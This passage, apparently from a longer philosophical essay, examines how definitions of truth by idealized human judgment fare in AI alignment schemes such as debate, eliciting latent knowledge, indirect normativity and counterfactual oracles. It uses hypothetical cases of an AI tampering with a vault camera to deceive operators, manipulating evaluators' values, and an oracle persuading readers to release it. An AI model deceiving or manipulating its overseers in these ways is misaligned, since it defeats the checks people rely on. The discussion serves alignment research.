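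Buhl and colleagues hypothesize that M produces correct answers, rather than defining correct answers as the ones M produces. Their argument for safety therefore has to show both that the trained AI's answers match those of a slightly altered M and that such answers are mostly true. The second claim would need no defense if M defined truth, but they list several ways it could fail. An argument might use a word in different senses in different branches, and judges who see only the ends of the branches wouldn't notice. Some truths may be knowable only through long experience with examples and hard to defend by explicit argument. People may also have systematic biases, so the developers would need to show that human errors are limited "with respect to reality", for instance by testing judges on mathematical questions with known answers.

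Experiments rely on the same distinction. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate in areas where researchers can verify the answer without the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.61 percent, so they were still wrong more than two-fifths of the time. Zhang and colleagues build the distinction into their theory by assigning each statement a truth-value that neither the person nor the AI can look up. They then calculate how often a person who sometimes makes checking mistakes will accept a false statement.

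The definition could still appeal to a much better judge than the people in these experiments, but such judges might disagree with one another. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current proposals assume one person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. Experts may continue to disagree on some questions, such as how relevant a particular experiment is to whether an AI is secretly pursuing its own goals. If equally well-informed people would disagree about P, the biconditional doesn't determine whether P is true until someone specifies whose judgment counts.

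Even one person's verdict may depend on how they learn the facts. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that an AI can influence how people interpret evidence by the way it presents it, without saying anything false. The condition K requires people to learn everything relevant that the AI knows, but it does not specify the order or the source. Two people could satisfy K, one by reading a neutral summary and the other by listening to a skilled advocate, and reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment.

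## Which questions put to an AI are exposed to the fallacy, and do the repairs help?

The biconditional P ↔ (K □→ J(P)) has the same form as the definition that fails for the chameleon. It counts an AI's answer as correct if the people who asked would accept it after learning everything relevant that the AI knows. It fails for questions whose correct answer would change if the people asking learned these things.

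### Five questions

Suppose the diamond was in the vault at noon yesterday. Last night the AI altered the camera by exploiting an effect in transistors that no human understands. This evening it will carry out a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, and the operators watching the video will believe the diamond is safe. This afternoon, one operator has to decide whether to approve a payment to a supplier. The AI knows that the supplier is a front for thieves, but the operator doesn't, and she is going to approve the payment. A sealed box in the vault contains a strip of light-sensitive paper, which is white now but will darken as soon as anyone opens the box.

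The operators ask the AI five questions, and its answers go into a log that nobody will read until next week. The table compares the true answers with the answers that count as correct under three definitions. The plain form is the biconditional above, and the provisoed form is K → (P ↔ J(P)). Under the two-situation form, an answer is correct if people who had learned what the AI knows would accept that answer about the actual situation, in which nobody has learned what the AI knows.

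| Question | True answer | Plain form | Provisoed form | Two-situation form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the diamond in the vault at noon yesterday? | Yes | Yes | No verdict | Yes |
| Does any human understand how the AI altered the camera? | No | Yes | No verdict | No |
| Will this plan deceive the operators? | Yes | No | No verdict | Yes |
| Will the operator approve the transfer? | Yes | No | No verdict | Yes |
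| Is the strip in the sealed box white? | Yes | Yes, unless people have to look | No verdict | Yes |

Applying the fallacy to these five questions is the present author's own argument.

People who learned today what the AI knows would find out where the diamond was yesterday, and finding out could not change where it was. The plain form therefore gives the right answer as long as the learning comes after the event. But an owner who had known everything by yesterday morning might have taken the diamond to a bank before noon, so a defender of the definition has to specify when K comes about.

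The same question about tomorrow is more exposed to the fallacy. Since this evening's plan removes the diamond, it will not be in the vault tomorrow. But if the owner learned what the AI knows, she would cancel the plan and prevent the theft, so she would judge that the diamond was going to be there tomorrow. The plain form therefore counts "yes" as the correct answer. She could avoid this by asking whether the diamond would still be there *if the AI carried out the plan*, because canceling the plan does not change the answer to that question.

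A response-dependent definition of truth gives the wrong answer to the question "Does any human understand what the AI did to the camera?" No human does, but people who had learned everything relevant would understand it, and would judge that they did. The error follows from logic alone, as it does with the claim that nobody will ever examine a certain pebble.

A more general version matters more in practice, because anyone trying to elicit latent knowledge would want to ask it early on. Suppose the operators ask, "Do you know anything relevant that we don't?" and the true answer is yes. People who had learned everything relevant that the AI knows would judge that it knew nothing relevant that they didn't, so the plain form of the definition counts "no" as correct no matter how much the AI has left out.

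Operators who knew that the deceptive plan relied on a fake video would not believe the video, so they would judge that the plan was not going to deceive them. An AI that gave answers that are correct under the plain form of the definition would therefore deny that this plan, or any other, was going to deceive the people asking.

If the operator learned who the supplier was, she would refuse the transfer and judge that she was going to refuse it. In fact nobody tells her, and she approves it.

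This question becomes harder if the operator reads the AI's answer before she decides, because her decision then depends on the answer and on how she reacts to predictions about herself. She might take the prediction as advice if she trusts the AI, or do the opposite of whatever it predicts if she is contrary.

| What the operator reads | Trusting operator | Contrary operator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Approves | Approves |
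| "You will approve it" | Approves | Refuses |
| "You will refuse it" | Refuses | Approves |

Either prediction comes true if the trusting operator reads it, but neither does if the contrary operator reads it. Better judges would not help, because they could tell us what happens in each row but could not find a true prediction to give the contrary operator. She resembles Gundersen's device, which turns the chameleon green when someone judges that it is red. Suppose she has learned everything else that the AI knows and reacts the same way to her own predictions. If she judges that she will approve the transfer, she refuses it, so even the form with the proviso is false of her.

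In the example of the strip of paper, the AI may know from its records that nobody has opened the box. People could learn this without touching the box, and would correctly judge that the strip was white. K is less intrusive here than Wright's conditions for color. But if the records were incomplete and people had to open the box to be sure, the strip would darken and they would judge that it was not white.

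### What the exposed questions have in common

The five cases fit Wright's non-interference condition, with K as the favorable conditions. A question is safe if P would have the same truth-value whether or not people learned what the AI knows. Learning immediately changes what people know and believe, and then what they decide and do, but it can't change the past. Questions about past physical facts are therefore mostly safe, while questions about what people know, believe or will do are exposed. Questions about a few physical states, like the color of the strip, are also exposed if learning about those states requires disturbing them.

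Whether a question is exposed to the fallacy depends as much on the time it asks about as on its subject. "Did any human understand at noon yesterday how to alter the camera in this way?" is about people's knowledge, but it is safe because nothing people learn later can change what they knew then. Similarly, the operators could ask whether the plan would deceive them if they went on knowing only what they know now. Well-informed operators could correctly answer yes, even though they were no longer in danger of being deceived.

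Rewording the question like this puts the two-situation form into the question by specifying the situation the judges have to consider. But the operators have to notice that the original question is exposed and think of the right qualification. For a question about the strip of paper, they would need to know that light darkens it.

One question about people, "Would we approve of this plan if we knew what you know?", is safe without rewording because P is already a claim about what would happen if K held. If people learned what the AI knows, they would be in the situation the question is about and could report whether they approved. This may be a better question to ask before carrying out a plan than whether the plan will deceive anyone, although the answer could still depend on how people learned the facts.

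### No verdict, or a verdict that needs a translation

In the first table, the provisoed form avoids wrong answers only by giving no answers. K is false in all five cases because nobody has learned what the AI knows. Moderate internalists could accept this limitation for color, since well-placed observers judge colors all the time. But people ask an AI questions largely because nobody is well placed to judge the answer, so the provisoed form gives no answer in the cases that matter.

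We could restore the verdict about yesterday's diamond by adding the assumption that learning what the AI knows would not change where the diamond was. This brings back the plain form, which gives the right answer. Common sense justifies the assumption for the diamond. It is harder to justify for a complicated machine, because someone has to know what the machine's state depends on, and the AI may be the only one who does.

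The form with the proviso could still be useful for training, since people can label the cases where K holds. But the AI then has to answer correctly in the cases where K doesn't hold, and the theorem of Friedl and colleagues shows that even perfect labels may not ensure this.

The two-situation form has the opposite problem. All its verdicts are right, but only because its judges have an accurate description of the actual situation. In the vault example, that description has to come from the AI's model. If the AI gave the judges its variables untranslated, they might be unable to find the diamond in them. If it translated them into a sentence such as "the diamond was on the pedestal at noon", it would already have answered the question for the judges, as when someone tells the outside judges that the chameleon is red.

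The two-situation form therefore presupposes the direct translator. It reasonably describes what that reporter's answers should be like, but developers could not use it to build the reporter, because the judges would first need the reporter's answers to know what they were judging.

The same holds for the questions about people. To decide whether the plan will deceive the operators, the judges need to know what the operators will see and how they will interpret it. The AI's model may contain this information too, in a form that is no easier to read.

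### Defining an AI's goals by idealized reflection

AI researchers have used definitions much like these for a different purpose, to specify an AI's goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach *indirect normativity*. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains that it specifies an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, because nobody knows how to write the values down directly.

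Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* contains a simple version. Let w be a possible world and U(w) its utility, a number that measures how good it is:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection

The AI should then choose the action with the highest expected utility. This proposal uses the two-situation form with a judgment of value. The person reflects in one situation and assesses another, so it doesn't matter that years of reflection would also have changed w. A world in which nobody has time to reflect can correctly get a low score.

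Paul Christiano, who later worked on ELK, tried to make such a definition mathematically precise. *What is paul-boxing?* describes the proposal's two main ideas. One is to put a person in a box, record everything that goes in and comes out, and represent the person by the simplest model that fits the records. The other is to work out what this person would do in a favorable environment with a computer to help, which Christiano calls "explicit" extrapolation. The AI's goal depends on what the person would eventually conclude there. The whole process could be impossibly long, but the AI doesn't have to run it all if it can reason about the likely result.

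The goal proposed in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) was, to Christiano's knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. Christiano did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

One objection is that the environment may change the person's values. Someone who spent centuries alone with a computer, knowing their surroundings were imaginary, could come to care about very different things. If they reached a strange conclusion about where a diamond is, we could say they were wrong. It is less clear what would make them wrong about what is valuable, since whatever they conclude is correct under the definition. Sobel's fully informed wine drinker is a smaller example of the same difficulty.

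*What is paul-boxing?* suggests using the model to define an indirect instruction, "do whatever it is that people want", instead of extracting a person's values from it. The definition would then depend less on the details of the model, and the instruction would lead the AI to ask people what they want when the time came. But by then, the AI may have had years to influence their answers.

### Keeping the evaluator out of the evaluated world

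Christiano and colleagues sketch a later version of indirect normativity that takes this danger into account. It assumes someone has solved ELK, so the AI honestly answers simple questions about the futures it predicts. A person then compares possible versions of themselves a day ahead, such as one who has eaten and one who has missed a meal, and picks the one they would most trust to make decisions. That future self picks another in the same way, and so on through a long series of delegates. The AI chooses its action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it, so nobody has to judge the distant future until they have had time to understand it.

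The series can go wrong even if each step looks fine. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips in the world as possible and designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, a person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. An AI that evaluates outcomes by what the person concludes after reflection would rate this one as excellent. The person can look back over the five years without finding anything wrong. Narrow ELK does not reveal the manipulation either, because it does not distinguish chance from a clever plan that people can't understand.

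Their proposed remedy is for the AI to rely on what the person would conclude on average across futures that look equally good in advance. This does not require anyone to detect the manipulation. Before watching, the person has no strong preference among the many advertisements they could see, and almost all the future selves who watched a different one would think a world full of paperclips was bad.

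This remedy fails in their second example. Human beings are adapted to air of a certain composition and pressure, and we are to suppose that a slight change would have no obvious effect at first but would slowly drive people crazy. Most possible atmospheres would then lead to madness, so the average would favor the conclusions of people who had gone mad, even though the unusual case is the one to trust. Christiano and colleagues therefore trust one situation over the average when it is closest to the environment in which people have historically lived. They don't want to favor whatever would have happened by default, because the default might include the marketer.

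The advertisement and the air change the judges, but not a fact like the location of the diamond. When the question is what those judges value, though, changing them may also change the answer, so a defender of idealized reflection needs some way to tell learning from damage. The rule about the historical environment is meant to provide one, but it relies on knowledge of what people need to think well. That knowledge has to come from outside the definition, like the knowledge that a flash of light is a good condition for judging a chameleon.

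The AI might also find it easier to please people by manipulating them than by doing what they want. Suppose people have asked it to gather resources for them to use later. Making money in a competitive economy is hard, but persuading the future owners of the resources that they are delighted with very little may be easy. If the AI's goal were to satisfy those owners, it would have a reason to manipulate them.

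To remove that reason, Christiano and colleagues separate the person who evaluates a world from the people who live in it. They describe this as a special case of "decoupled" reinforcement learning, which Tom Everitt proposed in 2018. The evaluator acts as the adviser in the advice model, living in one possible future and judging another. Making the inhabitants of the judged future easy to satisfy does not improve its score, because they do not assign the score.

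However, the evaluator can't visit the other future, and learns about it by questioning the AI through ELK. The separation may therefore protect a goal built on top of ELK, but it does not help solve ELK. If the AI's reporter were a human simulator, the evaluator would hear that the inhabitants were safe whenever they looked safe on camera.

Christiano and colleagues themselves raise two further problems. The evaluator may have different preferences from everyone in the world under evaluation. The AI also has to predict many futures that will never happen, including ones in which other people or other AIs make different choices. They think it fairly plausible that reasoning about these alternatives will remain an open problem even if someone solves narrow ELK.

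### Scoring answers that nobody reads

The log of unread answers kept the AI's predictions from affecting the operator. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turn this idea into a way of training an oracle, by which they mean an AI that can act only by answering questions. A highly capable oracle could still use its answers to influence the people who read them, and might persuade them to release it or give it more control.

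Their *counterfactual oracle* gets a reward only for answers that nobody reads. After it answers, a random process usually ends the episode with no reward, and people then read the answer. Occasionally an "erasure" occurs. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the prediction against it. If F is the quantity that the oracle has to predict and o is its answer, the reward is:

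R = I × S(F, o)

I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, so the oracle gets the highest expected score by answering with the value it expects on average. A common choice is S = −(F − o)². If the oracle expects F to have mean m and variance v when an erasure occurs, its expected score in that case is −v − (m − o)², which is highest when o = m. Since nobody reads an erased answer, o has no influence on m or v. The oracle can't improve its score by manipulating anyone, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen if its answer goes unread. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that the design doesn't need a reward, because a system that predicts the next item in a sequence can work the same way.

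The drawback is that people use the oracle's answers only when they read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the problem by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. These profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the prediction. If the public saw it, a company made 70 percent of its original profit plus 60 percent of the predicted profit, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for erased answers but not for published ones. Under the experiment's rule, even a perfectly trained oracle's published predictions would be off by 30 percent of each company's original profit, a mean squared error of about 19.

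An accurate public prediction exists in this case, because if the oracle predicted 10.5 for the same company, the company would make 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But rewarding the oracle for accurate public predictions would give it an incentive to consider how its answers affect the world, which the design is supposed to prevent. And in the case of the contrary operator, no public prediction would be accurate.

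If we used the counterfactual oracle's reward to define correctness, an answer would be correct if and only if it would be true if nobody read it. This definition would also commit the conditional fallacy, because leaving an answer unread can change whether it is true. The oracle would answer the question about the transfer by saying that the operator is going to approve it. If she read this, looked into the supplier and refused, the answer would be false, but it would have been a useful warning. It would be a mistake to read it as a prediction of what she will do after seeing it.

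In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, people read every answer. The oracle can only pick from a short list of answers that are unlikely to be dangerous, and people have to choose their questions carefully. The safest questions have answers that don't depend on whether anyone hears them, which is close to Wright's non-interference condition. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow questions that are *top answer preserving*, which roughly means that the best answer is the same whether the oracle answers or leaves the answer blank, even if answering changes other things.

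Asking which company will make the largest profit could fail this test. Suppose the oracle publishes a prediction for only one company. A company that would have made 24 makes 31.2 under the experiment's rule if the oracle predicts 24, which is more than the 25 that the leading company makes without a prediction. The oracle could name the runner-up and be right. Armstrong and O'Rourke write that in the worst such cases, the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". The oracle's judgment then literally determines the facts, but it does so by causing people to act, not because of what profit is.

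Using several oracles can also undo the precautions taken with one. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question and reading its answer, the first oracle will predict this, and its own answer will describe a world in which the public has heard the second. To learn what would happen without any prediction, people need the value of F on the assumption that both answers go unread, so Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking a second oracle after an erasure.

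The counterfactual design also needs a system that can check the answer without people's help. For example, an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. In the vault, the obvious check is the camera, which the AI has altered. Hiding the answer would keep it from influencing the operators, but the oracle would still get the highest score for saying that the diamond was there.
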